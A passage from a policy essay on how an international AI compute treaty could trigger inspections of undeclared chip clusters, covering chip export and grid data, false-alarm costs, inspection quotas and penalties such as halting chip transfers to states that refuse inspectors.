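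The trigger would also need frequent changes as chips and training methods improved. Both MIRI-linked drafts let the head of the technical staff immediately change certain limits, such as the size at which states must declare a cluster, if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The trigger could be updated the same way, although a council member under suspicion would have 30 days to look for a reason to let the change lapse.

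### Who would supply the data?

Only two of the four kinds of data in the Uppsala network are likely to reveal an undeclared site. The other two are volunteered readings, which nobody would provide from a secret site, and customer patterns, which a site that sells no cloud services would not produce.

Chip export records are harder for the host to falsify than electricity grid data, because the exporting country keeps them, but they would not give inspectors an address. Grid data could provide one, but it would come from the host's own grid company, which the government could tell to record an AI facility as an aluminium smelter.

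Suppose the trigger required both a gap of at least 1,000 chips in the national records and at least 5 megawatts of unexplained demand at one place. The hall would meet both conditions unless the grid figures were falsified. If they were, the agency would know from the chip gap that something was wrong, but not which building to inspect. To cover that case, the treaty could let the chip gap alone trigger a formal question to the government, followed by an inspection of its declared sites and warehouses if it could not account for the chips.

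*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a similar way for the United States to check exported chips. American officials or accredited auditors would visit data centers, compare serial numbers with those the exporter reported, and record every discrepancy along with the company's explanation. The treaty drafts contain no procedure as practical as this. The paper also warns that companies can fake what inspectors see, and cites the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. An automatic trigger that relied on such reports would be subject to the same errors.

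### What would a false alarm cost?

An automatic trigger as accurate as the stricter flag in the earlier worked example would send inspectors to about 20 innocent sites for every one or two guilty ones.

Whether members would accept this depends on what the trigger leads to. If the chips can keep running while inspectors count them, a false alarm wastes only some travel and staff time and causes some embarrassment. The embarrassment should be smaller than after a challenge inspection, because no government has accused another. Under the inspection formula, weaker evidence can justify a visit when a false alarm does less harm.

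A pause like the one Wagman proposes would be far more expensive. At $2 per chip per hour, stopping 100,000 chips for 30 days would cost about $144 million, and a developer in a close race would also lose a month. Twenty false alarms that each caused such a pause would probably end the agreement. The same trigger could reasonably start an inspection instead, with any pause depending on what the inspectors found.

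A sensitive trigger can also flag more sites than a quota allows inspectors to visit. The looser flag marked about 52 sites. If 30 of them were in one large country with a limit of 20 visits, ten would have to be left out. Visiting the largest sites, or drawing lots, would keep politics out of the choice. Letting the council choose would bring back the argument that the trigger was supposed to avoid.

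### Would a state obey?

Even if an inspection is triggered, the country's government can refuse to let inspectors in. North Korea did this in 1993, although the IAEA's board had backed the request for inspection.

An automatic rule might make refusal somewhat harder to justify. North Korea could say that the IAEA was acting on American intelligence. A government that had accepted a published trigger and seen it applied to other members would have a weaker case for calling a visit a hostile act. It is doubtful that this would matter much to a state already hiding 8,000 chips.

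The consequences of refusing an inspection therefore matter more than what triggers one. MIRI's draft lets the council demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions once it finds a violation, but again only by consensus. Drafters who wanted to keep politics out of the decision to inspect would also have to keep it out of at least one penalty.

Chip supplies are the most obvious thing to withhold from a state that refuses inspection. In Belfield's plan, countries that fail to comply with the agency's safeguards lose access to the newest AI chips. Belfield argues that stockpiling would not protect them for long, because chips go out of date within a few years. MIRI's draft already requires the technical staff to approve every transfer of AI chips, with 14 days' notice. A treaty could stop those approvals automatically on the day a state turned inspectors away, and resume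 them when it let the inspectors in.

This would put real pressure on a country that imports its chips. It would put much less pressure on China, which makes some of its own and has already faced years of American export controls, or on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips that everyone else wants.
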